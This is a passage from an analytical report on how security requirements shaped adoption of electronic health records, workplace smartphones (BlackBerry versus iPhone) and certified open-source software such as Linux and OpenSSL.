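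The largest subsidy came in 2009, when Congress set aside $30 billion to encourage the use of electronic health records. Bronsoler and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of hospitals used such records before then, and that 97% of hospitals reporting in 2014 had a certified system. Miller and Tucker give a much higher starting figure, 41% in 2005, presumably because they included simpler systems. By either count, nearly every hospital adopted electronic records within a few years, including those in states with strict privacy laws. The 24% reduction therefore looks like a delay that enough money could overcome. But the 2009 Act also tightened federal privacy rules, so its results don't show what money alone would have done.

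Data sharing rose more slowly than adoption of electronic health records. Hospitals that belonged to an exchange organisation had 51% of beds in 2015 and 62% in 2019. In a later article, Miller and Tucker argue that a subsidy for buying systems is not enough, because hospitals may have little incentive to share data. They also warn that well-meant security and privacy policies can hinder sharing.

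*Consent mechanisms and default effects in health information exchange in Japan* reports that the Japanese government has helped to set up more than 400 health information exchanges since the 2000s, but only 1% of the population has registered. The paper suggests that the way exchanges obtain consent may be one cause. Counting exchanges, as Adjerid and colleagues did, would make Japan's programme look like a success even though few patients have registered.

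### How close privacy law comes to a security requirement

Of these laws, the GDPR comes closest to a security requirement, because it requires firms to protect data and raises the cost of a breach. It also imposes duties unrelated to security, such as erasing data on request. The 22% rise in the cost of data covers both kinds of duty, and the study cannot separate them. A rule that required only encryption or access controls would probably reduce data storage by less than the GDPR did.

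The state laws on hospitals resemble security requirements less closely. A hospital needed a patient's permission to send a record elsewhere no matter how good its security was, and it could comply with the disclosure rule despite poor security by keeping its records in-house. The laws' effect is similar to that of a security measure that removes a useful function, such as a ban on connecting to outside systems. It is a poor guide to the effect of requiring hospitals to encrypt the records they exchange, because encryption would preserve most of the benefit of sharing. Consent rules for exchanges resemble security requirements even less, because they give patients a choice and need not change how well the system is protected.

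Privacy laws also place much of the burden on the customer. A European firm pays more for each gigabyte it stores, whereas the cost of FedRAMP approval or an audit report is largely fixed and falls first on the supplier. The fall in European storage therefore does not show that a security requirement on cloud suppliers would reduce cloud use by a similar amount. A closer parallel would be a security rule that makes customers do extra work for each record they store or connection they open.

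## Phones at work: from the BlackBerry to the iPhone

An employer has to set up, check and sometimes erase each phone its staff use for work. In the 2000s many large companies were willing to do this work mainly for the BlackBerry, made by the Canadian company Research In Motion. The iPhone had neither encryption nor remote wipe when it went on sale in 2007, yet it overtook the BlackBerry at work within about five years.

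### Why employers trusted the BlackBerry

The BlackBerry, launched in 1999, was built around the employer's e-mail. According to Research In Motion's *Form 40-F* (2012), a company ran a BlackBerry server inside its own network. The server took messages from the company's mail system and sent them to the phones, encrypted all the way. It made only outgoing connections, so IT staff did not have to open the firewall to incoming traffic. They could also manage the phones remotely and control which applications ran on them.

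Governments provided assurance about the BlackBerry's security. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, certified the phone's software in September 2007 in its *EAL 2+ Evaluation of Research In Motion Limited BlackBerry Wireless Handheld Software* (2007). The BlackBerry later became the first mobile platform to reach a higher level, EAL 4+, under the Common Criteria, the scheme whose laboratories Anderson criticised. According to Research In Motion's *2011 Annual Report to Shareholders*, British officials confirmed in April 2011 that it was still the only smartphone system that government departments could use for restricted data.

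*New iPhone* (Moritz, 2008) reported that the BlackBerry was in more than 40,000 big companies by June 2008. In a late-2007 survey of corporate buyers by the research firm ChangeWave, the BlackBerry had a 73% share and the iPhone 5% (Mottl, 2008, *Survey*). Security was only part of the reason for this lead. Research In Motion, the BlackBerry's maker, told investors that the 250,000 BlackBerry servers already installed made it harder for a new product to become established.

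### Forrester's objections and Apple's answers

Apple dealt with the security objections on Forrester's 2007 list one at a time:

| Date | What changed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Exchange e-mail, remote wipe, password rules and encrypted connections to company networks | Encryption of data on the phone, and remote wipe for firms without Exchange |
| 2009 | The iPhone 3GS encrypted its data | Encryption on older iPhones |
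| 2010 | iOS 4 let an employer's server manage phones over the air | Stronger authentication and logging for the strictest buyers |
| May 2013 | The US Defense Department approved iOS 6 | Permission for staff to connect their own phones |

The 2008 update mattered most for ordinary office work. Apple (2008) licensed Microsoft's ActiveSync, which connects phones to Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail server. Microsoft counted 81 of the 100 largest US companies as Exchange users that year, according to Business Insider's *How Apple Became The Dominant Force In Enterprise*. ActiveSync included remote wipe, so companies got the security feature and the e-mail their staff wanted in the same software. Garcia (2008) tested the update in *iPhone 2.0 Raises Device's Enterprise Profile* and found that firms without Exchange could not wipe a lost phone.

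Remote wipe can also come too late or fail, and encryption helps protect the data when that happens. In June 2008 the analyst Jack Gold told InternetNews.com (in an article republished by Datamation) that a user might not report a lost phone for days, and that a thief could switch off its radio so that the wipe command never arrived. If the phone's data is encrypted, the thief still needs the passcode to read it.

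Forrester had also objected that the iPhone had no physical keyboard and no removable battery. Apple never added either, and companies bought the phone anyway. Some of the reasons IT departments gave for refusing it were therefore preferences they could give up. Apple did address the security objections, but they might have faded in the same way if it had not.

### How an employer manages a phone

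Mobile device management software lets an employer set rules for phones, check that the phones comply and erase company data from them. Our hospital, for example, might use it on its nurses' iPhones.

A nurse first enrols her phone by opening a link from the hospital, signing in and installing a profile, which is a file of settings for e-mail, passwords and network access. Apple's 2008 tools already worked this way. Under iOS 4, enrolment also linked the phone to the hospital's management server, which could change the settings later without sending her another file.

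The server next applies the hospital's policy, which might require a passcode, encryption and a lock after five idle minutes. The phone applies these rules and reports its status, and the mail server can refuse any phone that does not comply. Forrester's 2010 report recommended seven policies for the iPhone. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they included encrypted e-mail sessions, a passcode, a profile that outsiders cannot alter, and automatic erasure after several failed attempts to unlock the phone.

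If a nurse loses her phone, she calls the hospital's IT department, which uses a server to send the phone a wipe command. The phone erases itself when it next connects. If she owns the phone, she will not want the hospital to delete her family photographs, so the hospital needs a way to remove only the work data. This is possible only if the phone keeps work and personal data apart, and Research In Motion, Samsung and others later built products that do this.

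### The phones that misreported their encryption

This system depends on phones reporting their status correctly, and for more than a year the iPhone did not. Microsoft's Suneja (2009) explained in *Exchange ActiveSync and iPhone OS 3.1* that a company could set its Exchange server to admit only phones that encrypted their data. Before the 3.1 update in September 2009, iPhones without encryption could still connect to such a server. The update corrected their reports, and the servers began refusing those phones.

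Many Exchange customers then complained that older iPhones could no longer log on. Their companies required encryption, and staff had been using phones that did not comply. A columnist for IT World Canada, who lost access to his e-mail, wrote that the fault dated from July 2008 and that his IT department was unwilling to relax its rule.

The same update fixed a second fault. An employer could set how long a phone could sit idle before it required a passcode, but a user could choose a longer delay of up to four hours. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 3.1 and iOS 3.1.1* credits people at PepsiCo, Intel and other companies with reporting the fault.

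At these companies, a mistaken report of encryption was enough to let the iPhone in, although the data on it were no safer. Once the servers had accurate information, the rule could keep phones out. Companies could still admit the older phones by changing a setting, and Suneja explained how, but it is unclear how many did.

### What the adoption figures count

Published figures for the iPhone's use at work range from 5% to 97%. Elmer-DeWitt reported four of them in *Survey* (2008), *The iPhone dons a suit and tie* (2009), *IT Survey* (2010) and *iPhone tops BlackBerry among mobile workers in iPass survey* (2011).

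| Date | Figure | What it counts | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2007 | 5% | Share among corporate users | ChangeWave |
| June 2008 | 35% | Fortune 500 firms in the trial of the new iPhone software | Apple |
| November 2008 | 14% | Share among corporate users | ChangeWave |
| November 2009 | 7% | Estimated share of the corporate smartphone market for the year | Deutsche Bank |
| July 2010 | 19% | IT managers whose organisations used the iPhone in any form | Merrill Lynch |
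| 2010 | Almost 30% | North American and European enterprises that supported the iPhone | Forrester |
| Autumn 2011 | 45% | Mobile workers who had an iPhone | iPass, a Wi-Fi provider |
| Early 2014 | 97% | Fortune 500 firms using the iPhone "in some capacity" | Apple |

The iPhone's share appears to fall from 14% in 2008 to 7% in 2009 because the two figures use different measures. Deutsche Bank's estimates rose from 2% in 2008 to 7% in 2009. The shares in ChangeWave's survey for late 2007 add up to more than 100%, which suggests that respondents could name several phones and that the survey counted firms rather than handsets.

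In Merrill Lynch's survey of more than 200 IT managers, 19% of organisations used the iPhone, but it made up only 10% of the smartphones in those organisations. If those organisations were of average size, about 2% of all the smartphones in the survey were iPhones.

Apple's 35% is an even weaker measure of how many phones were in use. The trial included tools for writing iPhone applications, so a bank that wanted to build an app for its customers could join without giving its employees iPhones.

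By 2011, counts of Fortune 500 firms could not show whether the BlackBerry or the iPhone was ahead. Research In Motion reported in April that more than 90% of these firms were deploying the BlackBerry, and Apple reported in July that 91% were deploying or testing the iPhone. If both figures were right, at least four in five of the firms had both phones.

### Did security features open the door?

If Apple's security features persuaded companies to buy iPhones, purchases should have risen after each feature arrived. In ChangeWave's surveys, planned purchases did rise after an update added remote wipe. *RIM (RIMM) Beats Apple (AAPL) In Smartphone Survey* (McIntyre, 2008) reports that in May 2008, two months before the update, 13% of corporate buyers planned to buy iPhones in the next quarter. The share rose to 17% in August and 22% in November.

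But the update also brought Exchange e-mail and the App Store, and a faster iPhone went on sale with it. In Apple's announcement, a Disney executive praised the company's work on security, manageability and integration. An executive at the biotechnology company Genentech, which planned to deploy 3,000 iPhones, instead cited how easily they worked with its e-mail. Disney already had hundreds of iPhone users before the update, so the lack of remote wipe had not kept the phone out of the company completely.

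Encryption came later and with fewer other changes, but its effect is hard to see because iPhones' encryption status had been misreported. Companies that required encryption could already have allowed unencrypted iPhones. Deutsche Bank's analyst listed user satisfaction, the on-screen keyboard, business applications and weak competitors as reasons for the growth in 2009, but did not list encryption.

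In July 2010, Merrill Lynch asked IT managers who refused the iPhone why they did so. The three most common reasons were that their current phones were good enough (34%), that the iPhone or its contract cost too much (27%) and that it tied them to AT&T (14%). Security ranked lower, which could mean that Apple's improvements had removed the objection or that security had never mattered much. Security mattered most to government respondents, who also reported the least use of the iPhone.

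### Did employees force the change?

Mark Seery, a former IT manager, told Moritz in 2008 that users would bring the iPhone into companies, because the IT team "certainly isn't going to be the ones asking for it". In a ChangeWave survey that July, 56% of consumers wanted an iPhone and 23% were waiting for a BlackBerry.

Of the 2,300 mobile workers iPass surveyed in 2011, 42% used a personal phone for work, up from 34% a year earlier, according to AppleInsider. Computerworld reported from the same research that 73% of enterprises let devices that IT did not manage access company resources. So most of these employers did not strictly require central management, much as many later tolerated staff using unapproved cloud and AI services.

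Research In Motion's 2012 filing supports this account. The company acknowledged that some IT departments that had once required the BlackBerry for its security and reliability now let employees choose a competitor's phone. It had little reason to invent such bad news for its investors, although blaming a change in customers' policies was easier than blaming its own phones.

Employee demand does not explain everything, however, because companies and employees bought different phones. The research firm IDC forecast worldwide shipments for 2012 separately for each group, and AppleInsider's *iPhone and Android to surpass BlackBerry in enterprise for first time* gives the figures:

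| Phones for work, 2012 forecast | Bought by employees | Bought by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 87.7 million | 15.1 million |
| iPhone | 37.1 million | 31.1 million |

Employees were expected to buy more than twice as many Android phones as iPhones, and companies twice as many iPhones as Android phones. Companies were therefore not expected to simply follow their staff's preferences. HotHardware's *Android and iOS Device Replacing BlackBerry In The Enterprise In Droves* reports IDC's explanation that Apple had a tight security model, while Android had more security gaps than many companies would accept. Price could also explain part of the difference, since many Android phones were cheap and people spending their own money may care more about price than companies do.

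### Applications and ease of use

Employees wanted the iPhone for reasons that had little to do with security. In ChangeWave's late-2007 survey, before Apple had met any of the security objections, 59% of the iPhone's corporate users were very satisfied with it, compared with 47% for the BlackBerry. Datamation's *RIM Facing Mass Defection Over BlackBerry Blunders* (2011) reported a much wider gap in another survey, in which 44% of iPhone users but only 14% of BlackBerry users were happy with their phones.

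Applications made the phone useful for more than e-mail. Forrester had called their absence a "showstopper" for companies that wanted, for example, to give sales staff a mobile customer database. By late 2009, Deutsche Bank counted about 6,000 business applications among the 95,000 available for the iPhone. Rash (2017) concluded in *How the iPhone Transformed Business Computing in a Decade* that the iPhone became a corporate standard because it had redefined mobile computing, not because of its encryption.

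This explanation fits with the one about employee demand, since good applications gave employees a reason to ask for the phone. Neither explains why companies preferred the iPhone to Android when employees did not, because Android also had applications and many users. Security and central control are more plausible reasons for that preference.

### Why the most secure phone lost

The BlackBerry is a strong counterexample to the idea that better security wins customers. FutureFive's *iPhone becomes smart choice for companies* reported that IDC still called it "the gold standard for security" but predicted that falling interest from consumers and developers would hurt it. Tom's Hardware reported that the BlackBerry's share among mobile workers surveyed by iPass fell from 32% in 2011 to 26% in 2012, while the iPhone's rose from 45% to 53%.

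A buyer can treat security as a minimum requirement, rejecting any phone that falls short and choosing among the rest on other grounds. Alternatively, the buyer may accept less convenience or a higher price for extra security, even when every phone on offer meets the minimum.

Suppose employers treat security only as a condition of entry. On an invented scale of 0 to 10, the BlackBerry scores 9 for security and 5 for usefulness. The iPhone scores 8 for usefulness, and its security improves from 3 to 6. Each employer buys the most useful phone that meets its minimum:

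| Employer's minimum security | Choice when the iPhone scores 3 | Choice when the iPhone scores 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | iPhone | iPhone |
| 5 | BlackBerry | iPhone |
| 8 | BlackBerry | BlackBerry |

The iPhone's improvement wins over the middle employer, even though the BlackBerry is still far more secure. Raising the BlackBerry's score from 9 to 10 would not win over any employer. A supplier in this market gains from security work that takes its product past a buyer's minimum, and then has to compete for that buyer on something else.

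The BlackBerry's history fits this pattern fairly well. Forrester judged in 2010 that the iPhone met the basic needs of most enterprises, but that the BlackBerry still suited those that needed stronger authentication, resistance to attack, management or logging. BlackBerry's chief information officer described a similar split inside banks in Computerwoche's *BlackBerry CIO on Mobile Security, BYOD and the Modern CIO Role*. Some banks with about 100,000 employees kept BlackBerrys for about 30,000 traders and others with sensitive work, and wanted to let the other 70,000 use different devices. The CIO was trying to sell BlackBerrys to banks, and so had reason to emphasize the part of the market that still needed them.

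Security can still lead some buyers to choose one platform over another. In 2012 the US immigration enforcement agency ordered iPhones for more than 17,600 employees because the BlackBerry could "no longer meet the mobile technology needs of the agency", Reuters' *Immigration And Customs Enforcement To Drop BlackBerry, Adopt iPhone* (2012) reported. The agency had also considered Android but, according to Computerworld, preferred Apple because Apple's strict control of the phone and its operating system gave the agency the most control and the most reliable service. The Christian Science Monitor's *BlackBerry 10 to be tested by US government agency* reported that the agency soon agreed to test the next BlackBerry as well, so its decision was less final than the headlines suggested.

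Other buyers left because the BlackBerry, though secure, had become unreliable. The US transport safety board, whose investigators need working phones at crash sites, said its BlackBerrys had been "failing both at inopportune times and at an unacceptable rate".

### The Defense Department's approvals

The US Defense Department had the clearest entry condition. A phone could connect to its networks only if officials had approved a security guide for configuring that type of device, according to Dice Insights' *DOD Approves Apple iOS 6 for Military Networks* (2013). Officials approved the guides for the BlackBerry 10 and for Samsung's Knox, a security system for Android phones, in early May 2013. They approved Apple's iOS 6 about two weeks later, according to McCalley's *Next-gen Apple devices cleared to join Defense IT networks*.

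DVIDS's *Officials Approve Guide for Government-issued iOS 6 Devices* (2013) reports that the Defense Department had more than 600,000 phones and tablets, including about 470,000 BlackBerrys, 41,000 Apple devices and 8,700 Android devices. BlackBerrys therefore made up as much as 78% of the total, years after they had begun to lose share among private employers. The iPhone had entered many companies through employees who connected their own phones, but the department barred this.

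This contrast is some of the best evidence that security requirements kept the iPhone out of places where people would otherwise have used it. But it compares two very different kinds of employer. A large military organisation also replaces equipment slowly, and this one had invested in BlackBerry servers for years. The department's 41,000 Apple devices, some in pilot projects, show that it had begun using Apple products before it approved iOS 6.

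Approval did not guarantee orders either. Officials said that purchases would depend on each organisation's needs and funding. Approval made the phones an option, but Samsung and Apple still had to persuade military buyers to replace phones that already worked on their networks.

### What Android adds

Companies began using Android before its main security products for work existed. In ChangeWave's surveys, the share of companies using it rose from 3% in November 2009 to 16% in August 2010 (Hodgkins, 2010). The BlackBerry was still at 66%. Android's rise followed the launch of popular phones such as Motorola's Droid, which supports the view that people wanted the phones first and companies dealt with security afterwards.

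Samsung's Knox, introduced in 2013, kept work applications and data in a protected area of the phone. In 2015, Google's Android for Work brought a similar separation to Android phones more generally. If Android's security gaps had been the main reason companies bought iPhones, these products should have led companies to buy more Android phones for their staff. They should have had less effect on the phones employees bought for themselves, since employees already preferred Android.

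From 2013 to 2015, Samsung's phones had Knox, while most other Android phones had no equivalent from Google. To test whether Knox helped Samsung sell to companies, a researcher with sales records could compare the change in corporate purchases of Samsung phones with the change for other Android makers. Samsung might have gained for other reasons, so the researcher would also need to check whether consumer sales changed in the same way.

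### Evidence beyond company histories

The surveys, forecasts and government records in this case go beyond the manufacturers' own accounts, but none isolates the effect of a security feature. ChangeWave surveyed members of its own network of professionals, and iPass asked which phones workers had, but not why their employers allowed them. IDC's figures for 2012 were forecasts. The immigration agency's contract documents give one buyer's own reasons, but officials wrote the documents to justify a decision they had already made.

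The iPhone update of September 2009 could support a stronger test. It stopped older iPhones from working at companies that enforced encryption, but not at others, while the new iPhone 3GS worked at both. Exchange server records could show what happened next in each group. If employees at the stricter companies replaced their old iPhones with the 3GS, Apple had to offer encryption to keep those customers. If the companies turned off the rule instead, employee demand outweighed the requirement.

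## Open-source software: certification, paid support and new legal duties

Samsung and Apple hoped to sell more phones, so they had a reason to help them through the Defense Department's approval. Open-source software often has no seller with that incentive. Anyone may read its source code, change it and pass it on, usually for free, and its licence normally disclaims any warranty. Nobody has to apply for a certificate if a buyer asks for one, and a firm that pays for the tests also helps every competitor that uses the same code.

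Suppose testing a piece of free software costs $200,000 and 100 firms would each gain $10,000 from a tested version (the figures are invented). The tests are worth $1 million to the firms together, but no single firm gains enough to justify paying for them.

Two government requirements made this a practical problem: Common Criteria certification for products such as operating systems, and FIPS 140 validation for encryption.

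### Who paid to certify Linux

A supplier seeking a Common Criteria certificate first writes a document stating which part of its product it wants tested and what security that part provides. An accredited laboratory tests those claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. Drawing on experience as an evaluator, Patel (2026) estimates in *SoK* that the process costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years. More than thirty countries recognise the certificates, and US agencies can buy a product for national security systems only if it has one.

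In the early 2000s, evaluation assurance levels (EALs) indicated how thoroughly a product had been tested. Bekker (2003) pointed out in *Linux, Windows and the Common Criteria Security Evaluation* that Windows 2000 and IBM's version of Unix had already reached EAL4+ when Linux, the open-source operating system, got its first certificate. That certificate, at EAL2+, covered the German company SuSE's version of Linux on IBM servers. The report from Germany's information security agency, BSI (2003), names IBM as the sponsor.

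IBM also sponsored the evaluation of Red Hat's Linux that BSI (2004) certified. A later Red Hat version reached EAL4+ on IBM servers in February 2006, again in an evaluation done for IBM, according to Help Net Security's *atsec information security Completes Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 CAPP/EAL4+ Common Criteria* (2006). Oracle submitted Red Hat's Linux for a separate evaluation, eWeek reported. IBM could recover the cost of certifying free software by selling servers that ran Linux, and Oracle could do so by selling databases that ran on it.

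IBM expected the certificate to bring in orders. InternetNews' *Linux Gets U.S. Government Stamp of Approval* quotes an IBM manager who said he knew of at least a dozen Linux-based Defense Department contracts in the company's queue. He was promoting the product, and the queued contracts might not have become sales, but they are what we would expect if the requirement had been keeping Linux out.

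Other Linux suppliers benefited too. Edge (2003), in *Security Certification*, reports that IBM and SuSE published much of their design documentation and test plans, which a consultant at the evaluation firm said would make it significantly cheaper to certify another version. To reach the next certification level, Linux needed a system for recording security-relevant events. IBM and SuSE built one and planned to release it as open source, which would let users have the feature without buying a certified product.

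The certificates were much narrower. *Common Criteria Certification Report No. P200* (2004), from the British certification body CESG, covers Red Hat Enterprise Linux 3 with one named security update on specified Dell and Hewlett-Packard machines. Edge also criticised the standard set of requirements that IBM and SuSE were using for the next level, because it assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". Windows 2000 had been certified against the same requirements, and attackers had broken into it many times. Certification could let Linux compete equally with Windows for government purchases without showing that either was safe on the internet.

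*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) matched Common Criteria certificates to a public vulnerability database. Among certified products with known flaws, a higher EAL, which means more thorough testing, was associated with lower average severity (a correlation of −0.28) but had almost no relationship with the number of flaws (−0.02). The products tested at each level also differ in kind, so more thorough testing may not explain the lower severity.

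### Five years to validate free encryption

FIPS 140 is a US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. Federal agencies that must encrypt data have to use a validated module, and FedRAMP applies the same standard to cloud services. *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53* (Vaughan, 2024) quotes NIST's position that unvalidated encryption provides "no protection" and that data encrypted this way counts as unprotected plain text.

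OpenSSL, a free library that programs use to encrypt internet connections, was the first big test of whether open source could meet this requirement. According to *OpenSSL FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (Marquess, 2007), a US military medical logistics programme paid for the validation with help from Hewlett-Packard. The process required a vendor, so the non-profit Open Source Software Institute acted as one.

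Laboratories usually test a finished program, but many OpenSSL users build their own from the source code. The validators therefore had to approve the source code and a chain of checks to confirm that each user's program came from exactly that code. Hoover reports in *OpenSSL gets hard-fought revalidation* that validation took five years instead of the usual few months. The money for testing ran out after the first year, but the laboratory continued without it.

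Competitors may have added to the delay. John Weathersby, the institute's director, said that companies selling similar products had filed complaints, each of which the validators or the laboratory had to answer. One complaint objected to "Communist code" because a developer in Russia had worked on OpenSSL. The validators suspended an earlier approval in July 2006 after extensive anonymous complaints. Weathersby had an interest in blaming rivals, but some of the documents he saw named the companies. Those companies also had a motive, since a free validated library could take away their government sales. By the time OpenSSL regained its validation, the approved code was more than three years old.

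Public money also paid for later versions. A Defense Department programme sponsored the module described in the Open Source Software Institute's *OpenSSL FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2009). For the next major version, several companies offered generous funding but wanted their own validations, with no guarantee of one that everyone could use. Firms could also copy the free module and have the copy validated under their own names without supporting the shared version.

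OpenSSL's *FIPS 140-2* (2016) announced that SafeLogic, which sells validated encryption, would sponsor a module open to all. SafeLogic expected to profit because it would know the module best when others wanted products based on it. OpenSSL later explained that SafeLogic had trouble raising the money, while the project's developers gave priority to a new encryption protocol. The project submitted its next module in September 2021 (OpenSSL, 2021) and announced the certificate in August 2022 (OpenSSL, 2022), six years after SafeLogic's promise.

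Funding has since become more commercial. OpenSSL (2025) sells technical support and a "rebranding" service, through which a customer gets a validation of the free module under the customer's own name. According to ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, validation under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, costs $200,000 or more and takes 18 to 30 months.

### When a security fix breaks the rule

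A validation or certificate applies to one fixed version of a product, but software has to change to stay safe when someone finds a flaw. In November 2007, months after OpenSSL regained its validation, the project found a vulnerability in the validated module. It had patches ready, but the rules forbade any change to the module without prior approval, as Route Fifty's *Flaws found in OpenSSL encryption module* (2007) reported.

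Marquess, who managed the validation, told users by e-mail that the project could work around the vulnerability without changing the most tightly controlled code. But the project had also found a harmless bug in that code, and the validators wanted both fixed together. Marquess hoped that approval might take as little as a couple of weeks, while Linux Today's *When Worlds Collide* put the full procedure at four to six months. Meanwhile, the validators declared the module's random number generator non-compliant. Nearly all encryption software needs random numbers, so this in effect revoked the whole module's validation. Agencies that followed the rule then had no valid version to use while the new one awaited approval.

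The same conflict lasted much longer after OpenSSL's developers restructured the library for version 1.1. Route Fifty's *Getting government approval of a more secure OpenSSL* (2016) called the new version more secure, but federal systems could not legally use it because it had not been validated.

Patel describes a similar choice for operators of products with Common Criteria certificates, who must either install a patch and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known flaw. A supplier can carry a certificate over to a new version through a maintenance update, but Janovsky and colleagues found that these updates did not always solve the problem. They examined 25 updates to products with flaws disclosed after certification. One update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Another left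 a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off.

The delay depends on how the rule treats changes, and regulators can alter that. FedRAMP used to face the same conflict, since cloud providers may need to patch a module faster than a laboratory can retest it. FedRAMP (2025) now generally prefers a patched module without validation to a validated one with known flaws. The rules in FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) allow updates to a validated module even for Class D services, the highest class, but the provider still has to start from a module that someone has paid to validate.

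### The same rules for free software

The US Defense Department used a lot of open-source software before it had a clear policy on it. In 2002 Microsoft lobbied defence officials against open source, arguing that it threatened security, according to LinuxSecurity's *Open Source Fight Flares at Pentagon*. By then the department had asked MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to find out how much open-source software the department was using.

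MITRE's *Use of Free and Open-Source Software in the U.S. Department of Defense* (2003) collected examples by e-mail over two weeks and found 115 applications in 251 uses. These figures show how varied the use was, but not how common. The survey found only nine examples of GCC, a tool that turns source code into working programs, although MITRE thought the department's true number was hundreds or thousands of times larger.

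MITRE then asked what would happen if the department banned open source. It expected at least a temporary shutdown of many or most of the department's web-based networks and services, a halt to some software development and a jump in costs. It also expected security to suffer, because 44 of the 251 uses were in security work, including tools that find weaknesses in networks. MITRE thought security would probably improve again over the long term as commercial suppliers fixed their own flaws. These were untested expert judgements, but they show that a ban meant to improve security could easily have weakened it.

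Most of the department had neither approved nor forbidden open source, and this uncertainty was already reducing its use. Some developers hid its benefits from their superiors because they feared being told that it was "unapproved". Some administrators avoided Apache, a free program for running websites, because they were unsure of its status, although MITRE considered its security record superior.

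In May 2003 the US Defense Department's chief information officer, John Stenbit, allowed open source on the same terms as commercial software. It had to meet the same security and validation requirements, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source software gets nod from DOD* (2003). These requirements were a greater burden for volunteer projects, which needed a sponsor such as IBM, than for companies, which could pay for a certificate out of future sales.

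Even after the memo, a defence official, Daniel Risacher, said in 2008 that the duty to consider open source alongside commercial products was "not well-appreciated within government", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Pentagon Open Source Good To Go*. In October 2009, Wennergren wrote in a second memo, *Clarifying Guidance Regarding Open Source Software (OSS)*, that misreadings of existing rules had "hampered" the use of open source.

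One such misreading concerned a security control that limited software with little or no warranty. The control targeted programs that nobody could inspect or repair, but some staff evidently thought it also ruled out open source. Wennergren explained that it did not, because the government could repair open-source code itself. The memo, which set no new policy, also said that nearly all open source counted as commercial software, to which the law gives preference, and that officials must have an adequate support plan for any software before approving it.

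It is hard to tell whether the memos increased use. The need for a second memo suggests the first had a limited effect. CSIAC, a defence information centre, later described open-source use as growing across the department but gave no figures, and use was also growing in private companies, which the memos did not cover. Old website scans could give a better answer, because a web server's replies often identify its software. A researcher could compare Apache's share of military sites with its share of civilian agencies' sites before and after May 2003. The comparison would work for only about a year, because the White House budget office sent all agencies a similar memo in 2004.

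### Selling assurance separately from the code

Red Hat built a large business by giving organisations someone to hold responsible for free software. Customers pay for a subscription rather than for the right to run its Linux code, which is open source. The subscription includes technical support, tested security patches, versions that other suppliers certify to work with their own products, and a promise of legal protection if someone claims the code infringes a patent or copyright.

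A hospital that runs its records system on Linux could download patches itself, but a new version of one component might stop the system from working. Red Hat copies the security fix into the older version that the hospital already uses, then tests and delivers it. It does this for about ten years after a major release. If the system still fails, the hospital can call Red Hat for help.

Red Hat's revenue grew from about $91 million in the year to February 2003 to about $3.4 billion in the year to February 2019, more than 85% of it from subscriptions. IBM bought the company later in 2019 for $34 billion. For most of the time between 2003 and 2019, anyone could use CentOS, a free copy of Red Hat's Linux. CentOS was built from almost the same code but came without the support contract, so customers who paid Red Hat must have valued something other than the code.

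Red Hat's customers were paying for more than security. The subscription also covered help with breakdowns, and some makers of business software supported their products only on the paid version. Red Hat sold other products too. Its revenue is therefore an upper limit on what customers paid for security assurance, and the true figure could be much lower. Still, the revenue shows that a lack of assurance need not keep organisations away from free software if a company can sell assurance to those that want it.

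### Components that nobody vouches for

Most open source enters organisations with no such contract. Black Duck, a company that sells tools for examining code, reported in 2025 that 97% of the 965 commercial codebases it had audited contained open source. Of the codebases it had assessed for risk, 86% contained open-source components with known vulnerabilities. The sample is not random, because many of the audits take place when one company is buying another, but 97% is high enough that the use of open source is almost certainly nearly universal.

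Security requirements seldom stop programmers from using open-source software because they usually apply when an organisation buys something. A programmer can add a free component with a single command, and that component may automatically bring in dozens of others, without the purchasing department asking for a certificate. A bank may demand an audit report from a small supplier while its own programmers rely on code that one volunteer maintains.

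A certified product can also contain components that its evaluators do not know about. Laboratories check public databases for known flaws, but they search by name. Patel points out that the search will miss the flaws in an outdated encryption library if nobody has told the laboratory that the device contains it.

### Did Heartbleed and Log4Shell drive users away?

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source library OpenSSL that let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, potentially including passwords and the server's private encryption keys. If organisations avoided open source for lack of assurance, Heartbleed should have led many of them to drop it.

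FIPS validation did not protect users from Heartbleed, because the flaw lay outside the validated part of OpenSSL. In *SafeLogic Responds to Heartbleed*, Potter (2014) told customers that the flaw did not affect their FIPS status but did have "a security impact". An agency could have fully met the encryption requirement and still leaked its keys.

Some large users left OpenSSL. Google created BoringSSL, and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system created LibreSSL. Both are open source and began as copies of OpenSSL, so these users kept its code and free licence while rejecting the way the project worked. Most other users installed the fix and continued to use OpenSSL.

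Heartbleed also changed who paid for maintenance. OpenSSL had received about $2,000 a year in donations, although much of the internet depended on it. Within weeks of the bug's disclosure, large technology companies pledged millions of dollars through the Linux Foundation to support OpenSSL and other neglected projects. The money came after the software was in use nearly everywhere, as one would expect from Anderson's ship-first argument.

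Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record what they do. An attacker only had to get a program to record a specially written line of text, for example by typing it into a login form. Log4j treated part of the text as an instruction, fetched code from the attacker's computer and ran it. Many organisations did not know whether they were exposed, because Log4j was often hidden inside products they had bought.

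Organisations continued to use Log4j, and many were slow even to update it. Sonatype, which runs the main public collection of Java components, reported in 2024 that 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. This is not a share of users, because automated systems download the same component repeatedly, but it shows that vulnerable versions were still in use three years after a free, safe version became available.

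These cases suggest that severe failures changed how organisations funded, tracked and patched open source much more than whether they used it, though use might have grown even faster without the failures. Heartbleed could help test this, because the flaw was in OpenSSL 1.0.1 but not in the older versions many sites still ran. A researcher could compare how many sites with and without the flaw later switched to a different encryption library. Sites on older versions may have been slower to change anything, so the researcher would also need to compare how often the two groups switched before 2014.

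### Ingredient lists

Log4Shell showed why a buyer might want a list of the components in a product. A software bill of materials gives the name and version of each component in a form that a computer can search. A hospital with such lists for all its systems can find every copy of Log4j in minutes instead of writing to each supplier and waiting for an answer.

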